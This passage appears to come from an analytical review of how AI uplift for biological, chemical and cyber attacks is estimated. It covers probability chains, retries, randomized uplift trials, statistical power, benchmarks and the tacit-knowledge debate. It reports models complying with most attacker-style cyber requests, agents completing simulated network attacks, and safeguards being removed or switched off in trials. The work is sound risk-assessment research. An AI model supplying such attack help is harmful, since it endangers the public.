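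### When success at one step predicts success at the next

Anterola and colleagues point out that the steps don't have to be independent for their chances to be multiplied, provided that each number is the chance of completing a step *given that the actor has completed all the earlier ones*. The product is then exact. It can be wrong when an assessor measures each step separately across a mixed group of people and multiplies the averages.

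If half of a group has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and the other half has a 10% chance, the average chance of completing all four is 33%. Using the group's average of 50% for every step gives only 6%. That figure is too low because the people who get through the first step are mostly the skilled ones, who tend to get through the others as well.

An assessor can reduce this error by estimating separately for each tier of actor. Anterola and colleagues do this in their biological model but not in their cyber model, where they acknowledge neglecting the correlation between steps. Some dependence remains within a tier because people with the same degree can differ greatly in ability, and Anterola and colleagues leave open whether experts' estimates for each step capture this dependence.

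The chance of success can also depend on how much harm the actor wants to cause. Walsh notes that a more harmful agent may be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of completing the plan. If the actor succeeds, severe illness may prompt a stronger public health response, which limits the damage. An assessor who raises the damage term but leaves the probability unchanged may therefore overestimate how likely the attack is.

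### Retries

A 2% chance at the hardest step is much less of an obstacle if the actor can try many times. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance on each attempt. Ten attempts at 2% give an 18% chance. In the four-step chain above, this raises the overall chance from 0.72% to 6.6%, almost as much as if the chance on each attempt were ten times higher. AI could therefore weaken a bottleneck just by helping people find out sooner why an attempt failed.

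This calculation assumes that failures are a matter of luck. But a 2% success rate could also mean that 2% of people can do the step every time and the other 98% never can, so ten attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. If people instead learn from their mistakes, their chance of success rises with each attempt, and the formula gives too low a figure. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by testing each person once, so they need to let people try again and see who improves.

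The number of attempts is also limited. Righetti estimates that most people give up within months, and some failures attract attention. If every failed attempt carried a 10% risk of arrest, even someone who never gave up would have only about a 17% chance of eventually completing a step with a 2% chance of success per attempt. Retries therefore help most when a failed attempt uses few resources and goes unnoticed. An assessor should assume more attempts for a step that an actor can practise unobserved than for one that would alert the police.

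### Alternative routes and layered defences

Some steps can be completed by more than one route. For example, an attacker might enter a company's network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the routes succeed or fail independently and the attacker can try them all, the chance of completing the step is one minus the chance that every route fails. If one route has a 20% chance of success and the other has 30%, the chance of completing the step is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%.

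Anterola and colleagues treat two of their biological stages, acquisition and delivery, this way. They warn that counting only one route through such a stage understates the overall risk. If the last step in the four-step chain had three independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance of passing that step would be 5.9% and the overall chance would be 2.1% instead of 0.72%.

The correction applies only if the original estimate covered only one route. Experts who estimate the chance of completing the stage "by any means" have already included the alternatives, so adding them again would overstate the risk. A poor actor may be able to afford only one route, and one missing skill may block every route. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that whether these stages offer enough real alternatives is still contested.

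In the same model, each defence is another step the actor must pass. Two independent checks that each stop 90% of attempts would let through 1%. If the same deception defeated both, as many as 10% would get through, in which case the second check would add nothing. A defence is also weaker if it covers only one of several routes. In the network example, blocking the 30% route completely would still leave the attacker a 20% chance.

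An event tree is a branching version of the chain, with a probability for each branch. Fixed probabilities don't capture attackers' ability to choose their route after seeing the defences. The National Academies reviewed the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* and judged that event trees alone were "insufficient to model terrorism threats". When a defence makes one branch harder, an assessor needs to re-estimate how often attackers would choose the others.

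Montague is optimistic about the balance between attack and defence in biology because he thinks technology can't make the attacker's early steps any easier than zero difficulty, while there is no obvious limit to how much defenders can improve. The chain supports his point about attackers, because no step can have a chance of success above 100%. But if an attacker's early steps still have a 10% or 20% chance of success, those chances can rise a lot before they reach that limit, and defenders' improvements reduce the risk only once they are in use.

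### Sharp and gradual thresholds

The logistic curve can represent anything from a gentle slope to a near-cliff if the modeller adds a steepness, s:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(s(m − x)))

With s at 1, as in the first table, one unit of uplift raises the chance for an actor half a unit below the midpoint from 38% to 62%. With s at 5, the same uplift raises that actor's chance from 8% to 92%, while an actor who starts three units below the midpoint still has less than a 0.01% chance after the uplift. A sharper threshold therefore concentrates the effect of AI on the few actors who are already close to it.

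Requiring several steps has a similar effect. For an actor eight units below the midpoint, one unit of uplift multiplies the chance of passing a single step by 2.7. If the actor must pass four such steps and gets that uplift on each, the chance of passing all four rises about 54-fold, though from an extremely low starting point.

A curve may also look gradual only because the assessor doesn't know where each actor's threshold is. Suppose each actor fails below a certain level of resources and succeeds above it, but the level varies between actors and nobody can observe it. The average chance of success across actors still rises smoothly with resources. Another attempt helps when the slope reflects luck, but when it reflects uncertainty about who is above their threshold, actors below theirs will keep failing until they gain more skill or resources.

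Policies often need a yes-or-no trigger even when the underlying change is gradual. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers strengthen their safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. They prefer this to a cut-off such as a 5% success rate, which would be harder to justify. No model released before 2026 had completed the simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

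The result depends on how much computing the model is allowed to use. In the tests that Anterola and colleagues cite, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every time on one budget may succeed on a larger one, so Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million tokens. This makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show what a well-funded attacker could achieve by spending more.

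Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. Two successes are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, and even ten failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 30%. To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues would apply the trigger only when the lower end of the statistical interval is above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success raises the lower end above zero. Requiring at least two successes, or a lower bound above some positive rate, would guard against one lucky run, but they would then have to justify the number they picked.

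## How uplift is measured

An assessor estimates what an AI system adds by comparing an actor's chance of success with and without it. The most direct way to estimate both chances is an *uplift trial*, in which researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without AI and compare their results. If people chose for themselves, the AI users might also be more skilled or more determined. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly, so in a large enough trial, any gap between the groups probably comes from the AI.

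### The steps of a trial

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a trial that Amazon ran with the firm Nemesys Insights on a model it had not yet released. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and nobody carried any of them out. The trial went as follows:

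1. **Choose the actors.** The researchers wanted people with a little training. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. More than 7,000 people received invitations, and 527 took part.
2. **Choose the task.** Each participant received a scenario with a fixed weapon, target and budget, and planned the remaining steps.
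3. **Choose the baseline.** People without the model could use an ordinary search engine.
4. **Assign people to groups.** One group planned without AI and another planned with it. A third planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second.
5. **Score the results blind.** At least two technical experts and two experts on attackers' operations scored each plan without knowing whether AI had helped.
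6. **Apply a rule set in advance.** Uplift counted as material only if the difference was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

In each of the four fields, experts judged that between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted plans reflected expert-level instruction. Only the radiological plans met the rule for material uplift. People with a search engine may produce plans nearly as good, so the quality of AI-assisted plans isn't enough to establish uplift.

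No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having another day to think. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the effect of AI from the effect of extra time.

### How design choices change the answer

Measured uplift can depend on who is tested, even when the task and model stay the same. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial in which AI raised completion of the easiest task by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. However, most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

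A study can also detect little uplift if the task is so easy that most people succeed without AI, or so hard that almost everyone fails even with it. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran into the first problem when they gave a harmless exercise with bacteria to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, which halved the gap from 40 percentage points to 20.

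Measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with a search engine, 25% with last year's AI model and 30% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over the older model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and found that control groups varied widely. Some had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts or use other software. Two properly run trials of the same model could therefore produce different uplift estimates.

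Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. They can count finished tasks, measure how long people take or ask experts to grade the work. Grades provide information even about people who fail, but a plan that scores 70 instead of 60 isn't necessarily ten percentage points more likely to work.

### Percentage points, ratios and odds ratios

If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 17%, the gain is 12 percentage points and the ratio is about 3.5. Researchers often report an *odds ratio* instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. To convert it back into a chance of success, an assessor needs the chance without AI, p:

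Chance with AI = (OR × p) / (1 − p + OR × p)

The same odds ratio can describe very different changes. The table uses an odds ratio of 4.

| Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 17% | 12 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 73% | 33 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 94% | 14 | 1.2 |

An odds ratio of 4 means "four times as likely" only when success is rare. If the baseline success rate is 40%, four times as likely would be 160%, which is impossible.

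On the logistic curve, one extra unit of resources multiplies any actor's odds of success by about 2.7. An assessor can therefore apply an odds ratio from a trial with students to an attacker with a much lower chance of success, but only if AI is worth the same number of units to both. That is doubtful when the trial provided a laboratory and the attacker lacks one.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, because it is easy to understand and has no units. But the baseline success rate limits how high this ratio can go. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety, which no model could produce if more than 20% of people already succeed without AI.

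When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but it could also be chance. If none of 50 people succeed without AI and one of 50 succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite because of one person. Zero successes among 50 people is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so the trial wouldn't show that the task was impossible without AI.

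### Trials in which almost nobody succeeds

*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power and call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if AI had no effect.

Trials need more participants when success is rare. To reliably detect an increase in the success rate from 20% to 60%, a trial needs roughly 20 people in each group. For an increase from 2% to 6%, also a tripling, it needs about 375 per group, and for one from 0.2% to 0.6%, about 3,900. Most trials are much smaller. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, would detect the increase from 2%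 to 6% only about 4% of the time.

A study can find no statistically significant difference even when AI has an effect. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier studies, one Anthropic model had an uplift ratio of 1.7 that was not statistically significant, while another had a significant ratio of 2.1. The Los Alamos result on the first attempt corresponds to an odds ratio of 6, but with five people in each group the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 100, so the data are compatible with AI making success less likely or far more likely.

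Researchers can use an equivalence test to support a claim that a model adds little. Before the trial, they set the largest effect they would consider too small to matter, such as five percentage points. They conclude that uplift is negligible only if the confidence interval lies entirely within that limit. A small trial usually fails this test, as it should, because its interval is too wide to rule out a larger effect.

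Methodologists disagree about whether to guard more against false positives or missed risks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous model. They would keep the 0.05 cut-off but raise statistical power to at least 95%, and they warn that strict corrections for testing many outcomes can hide real risks. Gupta and colleagues used such a correction, so although they found material uplift in only one of four fields, this is weak evidence that the other three are safe.

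A trial could satisfy both camps, but it would need about two and a half times as many people as a conventional one. If a developer deciding whether to release a model can't afford that, it has more reason to worry about missing an effect than about a false alarm, because a missed effect could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false alarm may delay a product or lead to unnecessary safeguards. Reporting the estimate with its full interval at least lets readers apply their own standard of proof.

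Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal significance tests make little sense for hands-on uplift studies, because people vary so much and samples are so small. They prefer to record in detail where people get stuck and how AI helps. They recommend dividing the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. This yields more information from each participant and can identify the bottleneck. But it also tests people on later segments they would never have reached on their own, so multiplying the segments' success rates can mislead.

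### What other tests reveal about distance

Trials are slow and expensive, so developers rely mostly on other tests. In red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous output. In an agent test, the model works through a task by itself using software tools.

| Method | What it reveals about distance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which knowledge or skills the model could supply | Whether the actor can obtain and use them |
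| Expert red-teaming | The most dangerous help that specialists have managed to obtain | Whether weaker users could obtain it, and what they could do without it |
| Agent test | Which steps an actor could hand over entirely | Steps outside the computer, and what a better set-up could achieve |
| Uplift trial | How much AI helps a particular group with a particular task | Other groups, other tasks and later models |

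The case for human-centred measurement is that risk depends on what a person and a model can do together. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that benchmarks test the model without a user, and that studies in which people rate a model's answers treat them as judges instead of users. Red-teaming exercises usually end once the model produces harmful content, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a large laboratory trial, notes that benchmarks don't test whether novices can draw out a model's expert knowledge or apply it during a long task.

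Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition helps explain any uplift. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the user may only be passing on its work, so their skill would matter little. If the pair does much better than either alone, uplift depends on the user's judgement and could differ greatly between actors.

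Human trials can't keep up with every new AI model, so Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit a statistical model to past trials, use it to screen new AI models, and run another trial when the predicted uplift was high. The idea is sensible, but there are few trials to learn from. Their table lists nine evaluations with different tasks and scoring methods, and gives no sample size for four of them. Predictions would also be least reliable for an AI model that could do something its predecessors couldn't.

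Tests of the model alone cost less than trials with novices and are still useful. A model that fails basic questions, even with skilled prompting, is unlikely to help a novice much. If an agent completes a whole simulated attack, an attacker may not need the skills to carry it out. A trial with novices could miss this if the participants used the model badly.

### What cyber benchmarks leave out

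Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that cyber benchmarks are a poor guide to risk because they don't measure whether attackers adopt AI or how much damage they do with it. The paper divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides part of the evidence about its frequency. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which they are more likely to do if it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool and whether it enables new kinds of attack or brings in new attackers.

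Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money. Because language models write fluent emails cheaply, many people expected phishing to surge after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. An industry group's count fell suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails probably wasn't what limited phishing.

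They also cite the computer scientist Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A benchmark that scores emails on how convincing they are may therefore test the wrong skill. The phishing totals are limited evidence, though, because they don't show how many people each email deceived or whether attackers chose more valuable victims. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that adoption may simply have been gradual.

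In a case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 neutrally phrased requests for the kind of routine technical help an attacker might want. Three leading models of the time complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. They still rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques without greatly reducing costs, and users still needed technical knowledge. That rating rests on judgement, since the study had no group working without AI, a baseline they recommend.

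They also recommend measuring cost, which researchers can miss if they only count successes in a trial. They cite work by the research organisation METR suggesting that, on tasks both can do, AI costs about one-thirtieth as much as human labour. A scam that takes $30 of labour and earns $10 on average loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the scam becomes profitable, even if the chance of deceiving each victim hasn't changed.

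The main objection is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing provides early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers still have to set priorities. Both points are reasonable. A benchmark can show that a capability deserves attention, but an assessor needs evidence about attackers before using its score to estimate harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's moderate rating applies only to chat assistants from 2024 and early 2025, not to systems that can carry out attacks themselves.

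### Errors in both directions

Studies can underestimate uplift when participants prompt the model poorly. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can train participants first or balance the groups by experience. However, if participants receive more training than real attackers would have, the study can overestimate uplift.

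Refusals can also hide a model's capabilities. In RAND's cyber trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused. If the developer plans to release the model with the same safeguards, a trial that includes refusals gives a realistic estimate of uplift for users who don't know how to get around them. It underestimates uplift for an attacker who can remove the safeguards or switch to a less restricted model. Safeguards may also change during a trial. Another interviewee saw what was supposedly the same model begin refusing more requests.

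People in the control group may secretly use AI, which lowers the measured uplift. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 30%, but a fifth of the control group uses it too. The control group's success rate becomes 14%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 16. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that people can easily use commercial AI tools after hours and that performance bonuses may tempt them to do so. Some researchers provide locked-down laptops or let participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty.

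Without bonuses, paid volunteers may not try as hard as a committed attacker, which can make uplift look too large. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most at the start of a task, perhaps partly by motivating them to continue. A determined attacker would need less encouragement, though Righetti's estimates suggest that most would-be attackers also give up early.

Short deadlines can exaggerate uplift if the control group would have caught up with more time, as it partly did at Los Alamos. They can also understate uplift if people need weeks to learn how to use the model or if AI mainly helps them recover from failures.

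Researchers can't ask people to carry out real attacks, so they use substitute tasks, which introduce errors. A trial that provides equipment and materials removes obstacles that might have stopped an actor, so its success rates can be far too high. A trial that tests one route to a harm may miss uplift on another. When experts grade written plans, AI may raise scores by making the plans longer or more fluent without making them more workable. Blind scoring doesn't fully solve this, because graders may recognise the style of AI-written text. Participants inevitably know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they work.

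Results also become outdated quickly. RAND ran its cyber trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and published it in May 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Users improve too, and one of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users can exploit a model today with how well they could exploit it a few years after release. A trial measures how well users perform at the time, but developers can't withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, even once users become more skilled.

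## Information, instruction and planning

In biology, AI mostly supplies advice. Home brewing illustrates the different forms this takes. A brewer might ask a chatbot for a recipe (finding facts) or ask how to change the recipe for a smaller pot and harder water (adapting facts to a situation). They might also describe a sour batch and ask what went wrong (troubleshooting), or ask for a schedule, budget and shopping list for a year of brewing (organising a long project).

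AI adds least when an actor needs facts, because search engines already find them well. The other three kinds of help are more like what an experienced colleague provides. They could bring an actor closer to a harmful outcome than help with finding facts does, but only if the advice is right and the actor can follow it.

### Finding facts and adapting them

According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics argued that chatbots gave people no information they couldn't already find online. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies pandemic risk, told the publication that getting one combined answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

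Models are better at finding facts than at applying them to a particular case. In a RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which specialised biology software suited a given purpose. Many scored close to 80% on general questions. All seven, including those that refused almost nothing, did worse when the question described a particular project. In a second test, where the models operated the software themselves, adding biological detail to the request didn't reliably improve the results. Lee and colleagues conclude that even a knowledgeable user may struggle to predict what information a model needs.

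In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues at SecureBio and Scale AI published a study of novices who worked entirely on computers. One group could use several leading models from mid-2025 and check their answers against each other, while the other had only the internet. They tackled eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet also had scores on four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three.

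Their accuracy was still low, at 5% without AI and 17% with it, according to a critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4 and an odds ratio of 3.9, so the published 4.16 is probably an odds ratio or an estimate from a statistical model. Novices with AI got about five answers in six wrong. If a project needed four such answers and each had an independent 17% chance of being right, the chance of getting all four would be below 0.1%. But test writers choose hard problems, and the problems in a real project might be easier.

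Scale AI reported that the gap between the two groups was widest on the longer, more complex tasks, which suggests the models did more than look things up.

### Written procedures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether non-experts can write a feasible laboratory procedure for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from its genetic material. According to CSIS, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for people with a leading model as for people with only the internet.

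Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes an odds ratio of 4.7 as "almost five times more likely", which is accurate only if very few people succeeded without AI. Without the internet group's success rate, an assessor can't work out how many more people could write a feasible procedure with AI.

CSIS also points out that the result concerns writing a procedure, not producing anything with it. There is some evidence on the later stage from AISI, whose internal studies, according to Transformer, found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. To measure uplift, an assessor would also need to know how many novices succeed at the same tasks without a model.

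### Troubleshooting

AI models have outscored expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting, a skill long thought to be beyond AI because it depends on experience. In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio and other institutions introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question describes what someone did and observed, and the test-taker must identify the most likely problem. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

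Novices with AI scored 28% on this test in the study by Zhang and colleagues. That is higher than the experts' average but well below what o3, one of the models the novices could use, had scored by itself. The novices' score and o3's come from separate studies, so the size of the gap is approximate. It still suggests that the novices failed to use much of the models' ability, because they asked poor questions or didn't recognise good answers.

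The test is also easier for the model than helping a novice would be, because an expert wrote each question and included the relevant observations in the right technical terms. A novice whose experiment has failed may not notice the important detail or know to mention it.

### Planning an attack

RAND's January 2024 study of attack planning, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, is now mainly of historical interest. In it, 36 experts, students and novices drafted plans for a biological attack with or without a language model. The quality of the plans didn't differ significantly, with average scores slightly lower for one of the two models tested and slightly higher for the other. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large effect, and the models were several generations behind those of 2026.

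Later tests with experts have found more uplift. In a trial for the 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on written biological tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The OpenAI experiment that Walsh used had given weak evidence of the same pattern. AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither change was statistically significant.

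*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This fits the idea that AI helps actors most when they already have the other resources they need.

The newest planning trial, in the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), again tested novices. It compared help from Reflection's Beam model with help from Kimi K3, an existing model. Participants planned how to reconstruct a virus, and graders checked each plan for 14 features it would need to work in a laboratory. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial is too weak to support that conclusion. The sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and a comparison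 between two models can't show what either adds beyond a search engine. Reflection also says that the results are not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans.

Most of these studies concentrate on designing and producing an agent. Transformer quotes Götting as saying that the operational side of a biological attack is less well understood. Operations can be the bottleneck, as they were in Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack. The cult made the chemical but released it crudely, killing 14 people when a better plan might have killed hundreds. AI is already good at logistics in some fields, so tests that cover only laboratory work could miss an important part of the uplift.

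### The largest laboratory trial

Plans and test answers show what AI can write. The best public evidence on whether novices can turn its advice into laboratory results is a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al.).

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. Hong and colleagues then randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

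Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had no teacher or written procedures, and had to work out which supplies to request. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

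The trial was less informative than Hong and colleagues had hoped because so few people succeeded. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed for a companion study, had expected 12% and 27%. At the observed success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Tripling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase an assessor would want to know about.

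The AI group did slightly better on the individual tasks, with higher success rates on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

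After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis deserves less trust than one planned in advance, but it uses much more of the evidence.

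Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks, provided "large" means well over a doubling. The trial doesn't rule out a smaller increase that could still matter when many people might try.

It is less clear why the models helped so little. People who used them more were no better at growing cells than those who used them less. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and one possible explanation is that novices needed to see the work done. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, offered Hindustan Times another explanation, saying that the models often produced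 quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* for SecureBio and RAND. To find out how much the models' wrong advice had mattered, they compared the AI group's conversations with the notebooks that participants had kept in the laboratory.

In one of the three core tasks, participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set, and a suitable method for combining them, before starting bench work. These choices needed only a computer, so a good model should have been able to make them.

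Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct components, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 12 finished the task, so the practical work seemed to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which components each person had used in their final attempt, and their findings changed that interpretation.

| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
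|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the practical work | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical work could therefore be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% from the original count. Nearly half of the 65 people who failed had a plan that could not have worked, no matter how skilled they were.

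If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, roughly twice the 12 who did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Better advice on this task also wouldn't have removed the other obstacles. Only four of the 12 who succeeded completed all three core tasks.

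The notebooks show that plans were wrong, but not always whether the model or the participant was at fault. A participant might have misread good advice or left out information the model needed. Rodriguez and colleagues report from the transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This fits the trial's results, in which completing this task was the only one of 22 steps where the AI group did worse.

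Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the most serious mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. The better advice is good evidence that the 2025 result is an outdated estimate of what current models can do. It doesn't show how much higher success rates would be, because no published trial of this kind has yet had participants follow that advice.

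### The case that practice and organisation are the barrier

Some scholars would expect even perfect advice to make little difference. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would put biological weapons within reach of untrained people. Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University researcher who studies past weapons programmes, finds that a lack of access to technology seldom held them back.

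One of her examples is a Soviet weapon that scientists designed at one institute and sent to another site for production. The staff there received detailed procedures and samples but couldn't make the weapon. They overcame the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the procedure to the site's equipment, staff and conditions then took three more years of experiments, and it took five years to achieve production.

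Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly when they treat it as a list of tips that someone could write down. Some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know that what they are doing is important. Some exists only in a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some is part of how an organisation works, including whether people can learn from each other. Secret groups usually start with little expertise, and the need to avoid detection makes learning harder.

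On this view, AI gives more written instructions to people who already had enough of them. Novices can't tell when a model is wrong, and even a correct procedure has to be adapted to local conditions. New tools may also require new skills, as George Mason University (2024) noted in its summary of an interview with her about barriers to biological weapons. The results from Lee and colleagues partly support this point, since agents could operate specialised software but not reliably. The results also suggest that agents may take over some of the skill that such software once required.

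In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera agrees that AI helps with research and early planning, but expects the later, physical steps to remain difficult. She describes laboratory skill in *Tacit Knowledge* as something people learn from a mentor, not from reading.

### The reply that basic skills are enough

SecureBio's scientists answered this argument in October 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire. Their objection is that critics put it in the same category as skills that most students pick up quickly. They estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

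| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

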